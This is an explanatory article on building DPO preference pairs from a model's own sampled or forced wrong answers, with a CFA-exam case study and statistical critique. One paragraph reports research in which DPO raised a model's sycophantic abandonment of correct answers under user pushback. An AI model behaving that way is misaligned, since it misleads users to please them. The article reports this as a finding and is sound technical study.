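# Building preference pairs for direct preference optimisation from a model's own wrong answers

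## How DPO learns from a chosen and a rejected response

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model good responses, and training makes those responses more probable. In DPO, they give it two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to write responses that score well.

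The worse response can come from a person, a weaker model, or the model being trained. In the last case, the developer asks the model questions and keeps the answers it gets wrong. This takes little effort, but it can go wrong in ways that are hard to spot in the data. Most of these problems follow from the loss function that DPO minimises.

### The loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (winner and loser). Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy,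 usually of the model as it stood before DPO began. The log-ratio of a response is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities:

$$h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less so. The loss for one pair compares the log-ratios of its two responses:

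$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. The full loss is the average over all pairs.

One more definition makes the bracket easier to read. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, define the margin as

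$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

which is the difference in the bracket with its terms regrouped, so the loss is just $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The margin is the growth, since the reference model, of the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected. It measures change and ignores level. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, so that it favours the wrong answer by 5. After some training the figures are −38 and −36. The model still favours the wrong answer, now by 2, but the margin is 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554. Figures of −41 and −39 would give the same margin and the same loss, although the chosen response would then be less probable than when training began (an outcome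 known as likelihood displacement).

The formula comes out of the reinforcement-learning problem that DPO replaces. There, the aim is a model that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ without straying far from the reference model, with $\beta$ as the price of straying. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution, which in logarithms is

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

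where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, sets the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ to $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both responses share a prompt, so the two $Z$ terms cancel in the subtraction, and what remains is the expression inside the DPO loss.

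The Bradley–Terry model fits inconsistent human preferences better than it fits answers that are either right or wrong. If the right answer beats the wrong one every time, the reward difference that best fits the data is infinite. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

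### The first step of training

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ alters it fastest. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

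Each update moves against this gradient. The square bracket therefore pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down, and the factor in front sets how hard. At the start, the model and the reference model are identical. The margin of every pair is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 1/2, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

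Every pair starts training with the same weight, $\beta/2$, whether its rejected response contains a fatal blunder or is correct and merely clumsy. The weights change as the model learns. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor multiplying $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.27 when a pair reaches a margin of 10, and rises above 0.5 if the margin turns negative. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this reweighting could make the model degenerate. But the weight depends only on how far the model has learned to separate the two responses, not on how serious the error is.

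DPO also pushes on whole responses, because every token contributes one term to the sum and every term has the same coefficient. *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a maths solution that adds 0.04 where it should subtract it. The steps after that mistake can be logical, but DPO pushes them down too. The one exception is an opening that both responses share token for token, because its terms are identical and cancel. After the first differing token, the contexts differ, so the terms for a phrase that appears in both responses no longer cancel exactly.

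Each response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response has more terms. A common variant of the loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, use this variant because earlier work found that it performs better and reduces the bias towards length. All tokens within a response still share the same coefficient.

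### Any consistent difference will do

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published for the loss takes the log-probabilities of the responses under the two models, an index of which responses were chosen and which were rejected, and $\beta$. It has no input for why a response was rejected, so the loss for a given pair is the same whether the developer rejected a response for picking the wrong option or for being long-winded.

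The two responses in a pair differ in many ways, and the gradient favours all of those differences at once. Over thousands of pairs, inconsistent differences tend to average out, while consistent ones add up. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* for log-linear models, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. The gradient at the start of training is $-\frac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average over the data of the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features. Training therefore changes the weight of any feature whose average differs between the two sides from the first step, whether or not that feature has anything to do with quality. Adding more pairs from the same source does not help, because $\mu$ stays the same. Real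 language models don't have fixed features like these, but Moya and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with neural networks and large language models.

The developer wants the model to learn correctness, which is one feature that can differ consistently between chosen and rejected responses. Any other feature that correlates with the labels is a shortcut feature. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), for instance, the more factual responses tended to be shorter, and DPO taught the model to write much shorter answers.

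DPO can learn from a difference between chosen and rejected responses that a reader cannot see. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied DPO data in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model drops a correct answer when the user objects to it far more often than the small one does, but the data contained no overt example of this behaviour. DPO on these pairs still raised its rate in the trained model from about 12% to 35%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels and left the texts unchanged, the rate fell to 0.6%.

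### Answer-first and reasoning-first formats

Multiple-choice questions suit this kind of work because the wrong answers are already on the page. A developer can ask for the answer and the reasons in either order. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) uses a matched pair of prompt templates for numerical problems: one requires the reasoning and then the result, and the other requires the result at the very start, with the reasoning beneath it. Take this question:

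*A shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 25%. A month later it cuts the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? A. £75. B. £80. C. £60.*

A preference pair for it might look like this in the two formats.

| | Answer-first | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | A. The rise takes the price from £80 to £100. A quarter of £100 is £25, which leaves £75. | The rise takes the price from £80 to £100. A quarter of £100 is £25, which leaves £75. The answer is A. |
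| Rejected | B. The price goes up by 25% and then down by 25%. The two changes cancel, so the coat costs £80 again. | The price goes up by 25% and then down by 25%. The two changes cancel, so the coat costs £80 again. The answer is B. |

The reasoning-first format is also called chain of thought. The words are nearly the same in both columns, but their order matters because each token depends only on what comes before it. In the answer-first format, the letter depends on the question alone, and the model then has to give reasons that fit it. In the reasoning-first format, the letter also depends on the reasoning. A developer who wants a wrong answer can therefore write "B." at the start of an answer-first response and let the model continue, whereas in a reasoning-first response the letter comes too late to influence the reasoning.

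Explaining before choosing changes some models' answers more than others'. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares three models on questions about support for affordable housing, using the choices they made without any explanation as the baseline. When the models chose first and explained second, their choices agreed with the baseline in 96.4% of cases for Qwen 2.5 14B, 79.4% for Phi-4 14B and 98.6% for Gemma 3 12B. When they explained first, agreement fell to 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7%, respectively. These are questions of opinion, so the figures show that reasoning first changes the answers, but not whether it improves them.

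Reasoning written before the answer does not always determine it, either. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Across four kinds of task, the answer of the small model Qwen3-4B changed at some point in only 32% of queries. That average is lowered by tool-selection tasks, where the answer hardly ever changed; on multiple-choice questions it changed in about half the cases. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar test to a medical model trained to imitate another model's reasoning, and the result is evidence against the model having picked its option beforehand. Reasoning written first can therefore lead to the answer or merely accompany it, and it would be rash to assume either for a new model without testing.

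The DPO loss does not make this distinction. In both formats, the answer letter is one token among a few dozen, and most of the terms in the sum of token log-probabilities come from the reasons.

### Self-generated responses

A response is self-generated, or on-policy, if it is sampled from the model being trained, under the same prompt that the training pair will use. The prompt matters because the loss uses the probability of a response given its prompt, and a response the model readily writes under an answer-first prompt may be quite improbable under a reasoning-first one. *DCRM* (2025) groups common preference datasets by whether the two responses in a pair come from the same model or from different models or people. Rafailov and colleagues intended both responses in a DPO pair to come from the reference model. Even these pairs are on-policy only at the start of training, because the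 model then changes while the pairs stay the same.

The most obvious reason to use a model's own errors is cost. Hwang and colleagues observe that step-by-step solutions written by people take time and money, and that solutions from a proprietary model are also expensive and tend to limit the trained model to the proprietary model's level. They instead sampled 100 solutions per problem from their own fine-tuned model and compared each final answer with the answer key. This method can label any number of solutions without a human reader, but it checks only the final answer. Faulty reasoning rarely produces the right number on a problem with an open numerical answer. In multiple choice, however, a blind guess among three options is right one time in three, and Hwang and colleagues warn that a correct option does not guarantee a correct rationale.

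A better reason to use the model's own wrong answers as rejected responses is that training then targets mistakes the model actually makes. Yamamoto and Kawahara note that the responses worth suppressing are the erroneous ones the model currently produces, and that sampling is enough to find them. Training against an invented mistake that the model would never make may leave its actual mistakes as likely as before.

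A model's own responses are not always wrong, though. Yamamoto and Kawahara paired a reference answer with whatever the model itself returned to the same question, and found that about two thirds of these rejected responses agreed with the reference answer on the facts. Ordinary DPO still made these correct responses less likely, and accuracy did not improve. Developers therefore have to check each response before pairing it. Where no answer key exists, they use a second model as a judge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of these Japanese models sampled four responses to each prompt from the model itself, had another model score them, and paired high scorers with low ones. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, settings that affect which errors appear.

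### Sampling temperature

Before each token, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the sampling temperature $T$ divides the scores first:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$, the model samples from the probabilities it learned in training. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between scores, so unlikely tokens come up more often. A lower temperature widens them, and near zero the model almost always picks the most likely token.

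Suppose that, for the question about the coat, the model gives the letters A, B and C scores of 3, 1 and 0, and that no other token is possible. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so C has a probability of 1/23.80, or about 4.2%. At $T = 1.2$ the scores become 2.5, 0.83 and 0, the exponentials add up to 15.48, and C's probability rises to about 6.5%.

| Temperature | A (correct) | B | C |
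|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 1.2 | 78.7% | 14.9% | 6.5% |
| 2.0 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

The small step from 1.0 to 1.2 matters to a developer who wants an example of each wrong option, because it lowers the chance of never seeing C in 20 draws from 42% to 26%.

Top-p can exclude an option entirely. A top-p of 0.95 restricts each draw to the smallest set of most likely candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. At a temperature of 1.0, A and B together have 95.8% of the probability, so C can never appear, however many samples the developer takes. At 1.2 they have 93.5%, so C can be drawn if the software applies the temperature before top-p, as it usually does.

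In a real response, the temperature affects every token, including those in the reasons, and each token is chosen from tens of thousands of candidates. Its effect on a whole solution is therefore harder to predict than its effect on one letter. In a pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of maths problems, *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) found that accuracy was fairly stable at temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and fell above that.

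## The whole procedure in one case: finance exam questions

In June 2024 KBTG Labs, the research arm of a Thai technology company, published *THaLLE* (Khamnuansin, Petchsod and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes using DPO to train two small open models, Meta's Llama3-8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B Instruct, on mock questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams. The recipe gets rejected responses by sampling at raised temperature, forcing the wrong answers that sampling misses, and moving arguments from one prompt format to another.

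The CFA exams are a three-level professional qualification for people who work in investment. Level I has 180 multiple-choice questions, and its average pass rate over ten years was 41%. AI models have improved a great deal on these exams since 2024. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that six reasoning models passed mock versions of all three levels, with top scores of 97.6% on Level I and 94.3% on Level II. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured 91.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Level I questions. *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) measured 89.8%, 91.8% and 82.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions modelled on Levels I, II and III.

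### The training questions

Khamnuansin and colleagues had about 9,400 mock questions from 2009 to 2019, each with three options, the correct answer and a written rationale. One question in their appendix asks how best to measure the annualised return of an investor who has paid money into an account every year for five years. The options are the geometric mean return, the arithmetic mean return and the money-weighted return. The money-weighted return is correct because only it accounts for when the investor made the deposits.

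The developers began with SFT. In their first attempt, they trained models to give only the correct option, and the models did worse than before training. Adding the reasons for each answer fixed this, which persuaded the developers that a model has to learn why an answer is right. They applied the same idea to DPO, where the rejected response would contain the faulty reasoning behind a wrong answer.

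### From questions to preference pairs

The recipe has five steps.

1. The developers put each question to the model in answer-first format, at a temperature of 1.0, and discard the responses that pick the correct option. Llama3 tends to justify its choice unprompted. Qwen2 tends to return a bare answer, so its prompt also asks for a reason.
2. They repeat this at 1.1 and 1.2 to draw out more wrong answers. The aim is at least one supporting argument for each of the two wrong options.
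3. If an option is still missing, they force it: they make the model give that option as its answer and then write a reason for it.
4. They build two answer-first pairs per question. The chosen response in both is the correct option followed by correct reasoning. Each rejected response is one of the wrong options followed by the argument for it.
5. They build reasoning-first pairs in a similar way. Forcing is harder here because the answer comes last. For any wrong option that sampling did not produce, they borrow the argument from the answer-first stage and put the option after it.

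In the coat question, the price starts at £80, rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. If sampling produced option B (£80) but never option C (£60), the result might look like this:

| Format | Chosen | Rejected | Origin of the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | A. The price rises to £100. A quarter of that is £25, which leaves £75. | B. The two changes cancel, so the coat costs £80 again. | Sampled |
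| Answer-first | As above | C. The shop takes off 25%. A quarter of £80 is £20, which leaves £60. | Forced |
| Reasoning-first | The price rises to £100. A quarter of that is £25, which leaves £75. The answer is A. | The two changes cancel, so the coat costs £80 again. The answer is B. | Sampled |
| Reasoning-first | As above | The shop takes off 25%. A quarter of £80 is £20, which leaves £60. The answer is C. | Borrowed |

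Two answer-first pairs per question come to about 19,000 pairs. Khamnuansin and colleagues don't give a total for the reasoning-first pairs, but two per question would bring the overall total to about 38,000.

They also don't say how many responses they drew at each temperature, or how many wrong answers they had to force or borrow. The second number could be large. In the earlier example about the coat, the model gave the three options scores of 3, 1 and 0. One draw at each of the three temperatures would produce B at least once only 35% of the time, and C only 15% of the time. On questions where a model favours the right answer this strongly, most of the wrong answers would have to be forced. Fewer would have to be forced on harder questions, and Llama3 got 46% of the 2020 mock questions wrong before any training.

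The recipe also gives both wrong options the same number of pairs, even if the model picks one all the time and the other almost never. This ensures that the model is trained against both, but the case for training on a model's actual mistakes is much weaker for an answer the developers had to force it to give.

### The results

Khamnuansin and colleagues trained one copy of each base model with SFT and another with DPO. The base models were already instruction-tuned, but the DPO copies had no SFT on the exam questions first. The team then tested every model on 887 mock questions from 2020, 360 from 2024, and Flare CFA, a public set of 1,032 questions from Levels I and II. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the gain over the base model, calculated from unrounded scores, in brackets.

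| Model | Test | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2020 mock | 54.2 | 57.5 (+3.3) | 55.8 (+1.6) |
| | 2024 mock | 52.2 | 55.0 (+2.8) | 53.1 (+0.8) |
| | Flare CFA | 63.9 | 65.7 (+1.8) | 64.9 (+1.1) |
| Qwen2-7B | 2020 mock | 57.4 | 66.8 (+9.4) | 58.9 (+1.5) |
| | 2024 mock | 55.8 | 65.0 (+9.2) | 58.3 (+2.5) |
| | Flare CFA | 68.3 | 71.7 (+3.4) | 68.7 (+0.4) |

DPO raised the score in all six cases, by 0.4 to 2.5 points, and SFT raised it more every time. The developers put the pass mark at roughly 65% for the two mock exams and 70% for Flare CFA. Of their four trained models, only the Qwen2 model trained with SFT passed all three tests.

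In numbers of questions, the DPO gains are small. Llama3 gained 14 correct answers on the 2020 test, 3 on the 2024 test and 11 on Flare CFA. Qwen2 gained 13, 9 and 4. (The 2020 scores only work out to whole numbers of answers if the test had 885 questions, two fewer than stated.)

### How much of the gain could be luck

A different set of exam questions, equally hard, would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is then

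$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Llama3 on the 2020 test, $p$ is 0.542 and $n$ is 887, which gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If we compare two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. When the two scores are similar, this is about 1.4 times the standard error of one score, or 2.4 points. A difference has to exceed 1.96 times this, or 4.6 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

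These models sat the same exam, though, so a paired comparison is more appropriate. It compares whether the two models got each question right, so questions that are easy or hard for both cancel out. This requires the answers to individual questions, and Khamnuansin and colleagues published only overall scores. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score, so the factor of 1.4 is no longer needed.

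| Test | Standard error of one score | Gain needed, unpaired | Gain needed, paired (rule of thumb) | Largest DPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 mock (887 questions) | 1.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 mock (360) | 2.6 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Flare CFA (1,032) | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

None of the DPO gains is close to statistically significant, even in a paired comparison. Pooling the three tests strengthens the evidence a little, but the gains are still well within the range of chance. Across all three tests, Llama3 answered 28 more questions correctly and Qwen2 answered 26 more, which is about 1.2 points each, with a paired standard error of about 1.0.

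The real paired error could be smaller than the rule suggests, because a model and its own fine-tuned version probably agree on more questions than two unrelated models do. Llama3 gained 14 answers on the 2020 test. That gain would be just significant if DPO corrected 32 answers and spoiled 18, but only 1.4 standard errors if it corrected 57 and spoiled 43. Both cases give the same overall score, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

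The six positive results come from just two trained models, and a model that happened to turn out slightly better would tend to do better on all three tests. The results are therefore not six separate pieces of evidence, and the chance of getting all six by luck is probably higher than the 1 in 64 chance of six heads in a row from a fair coin. Wang also lists the random seed used in training as a source of noise, and the size of that noise can't be measured with only one training run per model. Level II exams ask several questions about the same case, and Miller shows that such groups can make the true standard error larger than the simple formula gives.

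Qwen2's SFT gains of 9.4 and 9.2 points on the two mock exams are significant even by the unpaired standard, and its 3.4-point gain on Flare CFA is significant by the paired standard. Llama3's SFT gains do not clearly meet either standard. The results therefore support a real benefit from SFT on Qwen2 but leave open whether DPO had any effect. A true DPO gain of 3 or 4 points on the 2020 test would be compatible with the observed 1.6.

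### What the developers concluded about DPO

In Khamnuansin and colleagues' table, Llama3 and Qwen2 gained almost the same number of correct answers from DPO, and Qwen2 had the largest single gain, 2.5 points. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that DPO was effective on Llama3 but had "limited efficacy" on Qwen2.

The remark makes more sense if they were comparing DPO with SFT. Across the three tests, SFT gained 58 answers on Llama3, about twice as many as DPO. On Qwen2 it gained 151, nearly six times as many as DPO. On this reading, DPO worked about equally well on both models and looked weak on Qwen2 only because SFT worked so well there.

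They also report that DPO overfitted more slowly than SFT. Their early SFT runs on Llama3 left the model worse than before training when the settings were wrong, while DPO consistently improved it. They suggest that the reference model keeps DPO from drifting too far, which is plausible given the loss, but they did not test it. They add that DPO needed substantially different settings from one model to another. They give no value for $\beta$, so a reader can't tell how tightly the reference model constrained either run.

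### Gaps in the evidence

Even a clear gain from DPO would not show which part of the procedure produced it. That would take an ablation, an experiment that removes one part at a time. The developers could have trained one model only on sampled errors, another on sampled and forced errors, and a third without the borrowed arguments, but they report no such comparison. They do say that adding reasoning to the training data helped, but this doesn't show how to obtain the wrong reasoning.

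The tests also use only the answer-first prompt, so the scores would hardly show whether the reasoning-first pairs, including all the borrowed arguments, had damaged the model's step-by-step reasoning or greatly improved it. Qwen2's test prompt also differed from its answer-first training prompt in not asking for a reason.

The scoring script also takes the first option it recognises, so when a response gives its answer first, the argument that follows cannot change the mark, even though such arguments made up most of the tokens that DPO trained on. The developers wanted the model to understand faulty reasoning, but the test could detect that improvement only if it also changed the option the model named at the start.

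Part of the gain may have nothing to do with finance. The script marks a response wrong if it neither names an option nor repeats an option's text. Khamnuansin and colleagues say that training also made the models better at following the task, so some of the extra marks may have gone to answers that the script could now match to an option. They don't say how many responses the script failed to match before and after training.

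They never state who wrote the correct reasoning in the chosen responses. It probably came from the rationales supplied with the exam questions. A later report from the same lab supports this, because it describes using a model to generate reasons specifically for questions whose answer keys lacked explanations. If so, exam writers wrote every chosen response and the model wrote every rejected one, so DPO could have trained the model to tell the two apart by style.

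### What the lab did next

Khamnuansin and colleagues planned to apply DPO after SFT in future, since earlier research suggested that DPO works less well without SFT. The lab did so in *Thai Financial Domain Adaptation of THaLLE* (Petchsod, Balee and colleagues, November 2024), training Qwen2-7B for the Thai licensing exam for investment consultants. The researchers also simplified the procedure by making the model argue for every option instead of waiting for errors to turn up in sampling. They used the arguments for correct answers in SFT and those for wrong answers as negative examples in DPO. Other pairs came from several language models.

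The scores on the exam's three parts rose from 64%, 48% and 56% to 72%, 72% and 84%. The parts had only 50, 25 and 25 questions, so the model answered 17 more questions correctly out of 100. The training also included study materials and SFT, and Petchsod and colleagues give no score for the model just before DPO, so DPO's contribution is again unknown.

By January 2026, the lab no longer mentioned DPO when describing its finance model. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (Lertpiya, Khamnuansin and colleagues, 2026) lists SFT as the only training technique for the new version and does not explain the change. The lab started from Qwen3-8B, which scored 75.3% on Flare CFA before any of the lab's finance training. The best of the 2024 models had scored 71.7% after SFT on thousands of exam questions.

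## Getting wrong answers by raising the temperature

The simplest way to get rejected responses is ordinary sampling, because an imperfect model will get many questions wrong if it answers them often enough. A developer can collect these errors in four steps.

1. Draw several responses to each question, say eight, at a temperature of 1.0.
2. Mark each response against the answer key as right, wrong or unusable. Unusable responses are those that turn into gibberish, reach the length limit or never state an answer.
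3. Set aside the questions that already have a wrong answer. For the rest, draw another batch at a slightly higher temperature, such as 1.2.
4. Stop at a fixed number of samples per question. Drop the questions that still have no error, or force one.

*Step-Controlled DPO* describes an even simpler version, which kept the temperature at 1. Sampling stopped when a problem had one right and one wrong solution, or after 100 solutions. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). About 15,000 problems gave roughly 13,000 pairs, so most problems produced a pair without a higher temperature.

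### How many samples an error takes

If a wrong option has probability $p$ in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. In the coat example, eight samples include option C 29% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 and 41% of the time at 1.2.

| Temperature | Chance of C in one sample | Chance of C in eight | Chance of any wrong answer in eight | Samples for a 95% chance of C |
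|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.2% | 29% | 74% | 70 |
| 1.2 | 6.5% | 41% | 85% | 45 |
| 2.0 | 14.0% | 70% | 98% | 20 |

A developer who needs any one wrong answer will usually find it in the first batch. The second wrong option, C, is much harder to get. Suppose the developer draws eight samples at temperature 1.0 and, if C doesn't appear, draws eight more. The chance of seeing C rises from 29% to 50% if the second batch is also at 1.0, and to 58% if it is at 1.2. Most of the improvement comes from the extra samples rather than the higher temperature.

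If a question reaches the cap on samples without a wrong answer, the model's error rate on it is probably low. If the true error rate were $3/n$, $n$ samples would all be correct only about 5% of the time, so after 100 correct answers in a row, the error rate is probably below 3%. Training on such a question would do little to correct the model's actual mistakes, so dropping it loses little.

A cap is also useful for hard questions, where the right answer is rare. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, increased the number of samples per competition problem from 1,024 to 13,312. Some previously unsolved problems then received a correct final answer, but a check of the reasoning showed that these were lucky guesses, which would make poor chosen responses.

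### More samples or a higher temperature

At temperature 1.0, it takes 12 or 13 samples to have the same chance of finding C as eight samples at 1.2. The extra samples matter because sampling is often the slowest part of the work. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that each round of sampling took 2 to 2.5 hours on four GPUs, while the training that followed took one hour. But a higher temperature saves less time if it produces gibberish, which tends to run on until it reaches the length limit.

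The two approaches also produce different errors. The DPO loss uses the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1.0, so samples drawn at 1.0 contain each error about as often as the model would make it. Sampling at 1.2 over-represents rare errors. The distortion is small for a single answer letter, but it also affects every token of the reasoning. A developer who chose self-generated errors because they are the model's real mistakes loses some of that advantage with each increase in temperature.

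### How damage builds up in a long response

Raising the temperature increases the odds of the least suitable tokens by the largest factor. If a token scores $d$ below the top token, its odds relative to that token are $e^{-d}$ at a temperature of 1.0 and $e^{-d/T}$ at temperature $T$. Going from 1.0 to 1.2 therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{d/6}$. For option C, $d$ is 3 and the factor is 1.6. For a token that makes no sense in its context, $d$ might be 10.75, which gives a factor of 6.

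Suppose 23 such tokens are available at every point in a response. Their combined probability is about 0.05% at temperature 1.0 and 0.3% at 1.2. The chance of a stray token is small at any one point, but it adds up over the hundreds of points in a response.

| Length of response | At least one stray token, 0.05% per token | At least one stray token, 0.3% per token |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 1.5% | 8.6% |
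| 300 tokens | 14% | 59% |
| 1,000 tokens | 39% | 95% |

A short answer-first response can therefore tolerate a temperature that would ruin a long chain of reasoning. The calculation treats each token as independent, but a model can sometimes recover from an odd word, and it can also get worse after one. Wu and colleagues sampled responses at different temperatures and measured how uncertain the model was about each next token, always using its probabilities at temperature 1.0. Average uncertainty still rose with the sampling temperature, because the text already generated had made the model less sure how to continue. That probably makes another stray token more likely.

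### What happens to accuracy

The pilot study in *Step-Controlled DPO* tested a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model at temperatures up to 1.7 and found that accuracy fell only above 1.0. Lower accuracy is useful to a developer only if the additional wrong answers are coherent. *Step-Controlled DPO* also reports that suddenly jumping to a high temperature could produce garbled strings with no reasoning mistake in them, so its developers raised the temperature gradually within each solution.

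La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, counted wrong answers separately from responses that failed to give an answer. The study covered thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, with three responses to each of 50 ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy between 0.7 and 1.3. The share of their responses that finished with a wrong answer did not rise, but the share that ran to the length limit or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points.

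The table shows five of the thirteen models. The last column, calculated from La Rosa's counts, gives the share of responses that stated a wrong option in the required final sentence. These are the responses a developer could most easily use.

| Model | Accuracy, 0.7 → 1.3 | Reached the length limit | Stated a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 10% | 11% → 86% | 31% → 3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% → 27% | 0% → 29% | 53% → 38% |
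| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% → 58% | 2% → 9% | 33% → 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% → 65% | 10% → 12% | 25% → 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% → 20% | 1% → 11% | 53% → 55% |

The share of usable wrong answers fell in eleven of the thirteen models, stayed the same in one and rose slightly in one. Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly all of its usable wrong answers at the higher temperature. Llama-3-8B never reached the length limit at a temperature of 1.0 but reached it in 29% of responses at 1.3. Khamnuansin and colleagues sampled the same model at up to 1.2 for their finance questions, but their responses gave the answer first, so they were probably shorter and less exposed to this problem.

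These averages cover all the questions, including many that the models often got wrong at 0.7, so they don't measure how many new errors a higher temperature would produce on the questions that still lack a wrong answer. They are still a reason for a developer to check a model before sweeping its temperature. La Rosa found that either the share of responses reaching the length limit or the share with a readable final answer was enough to identify the fragile models, and neither requires an answer key.

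The marking script also needs checking. When a GSM8K response had no proper final answer, La Rosa's script took the last number in the text. Gibberish usually contains a number, so the script marked it as a wrong answer. A developer who used the same script to build preference pairs would fill the rejected side with gibberish, and DPO would teach the model to avoid text it rarely writes at normal temperatures.

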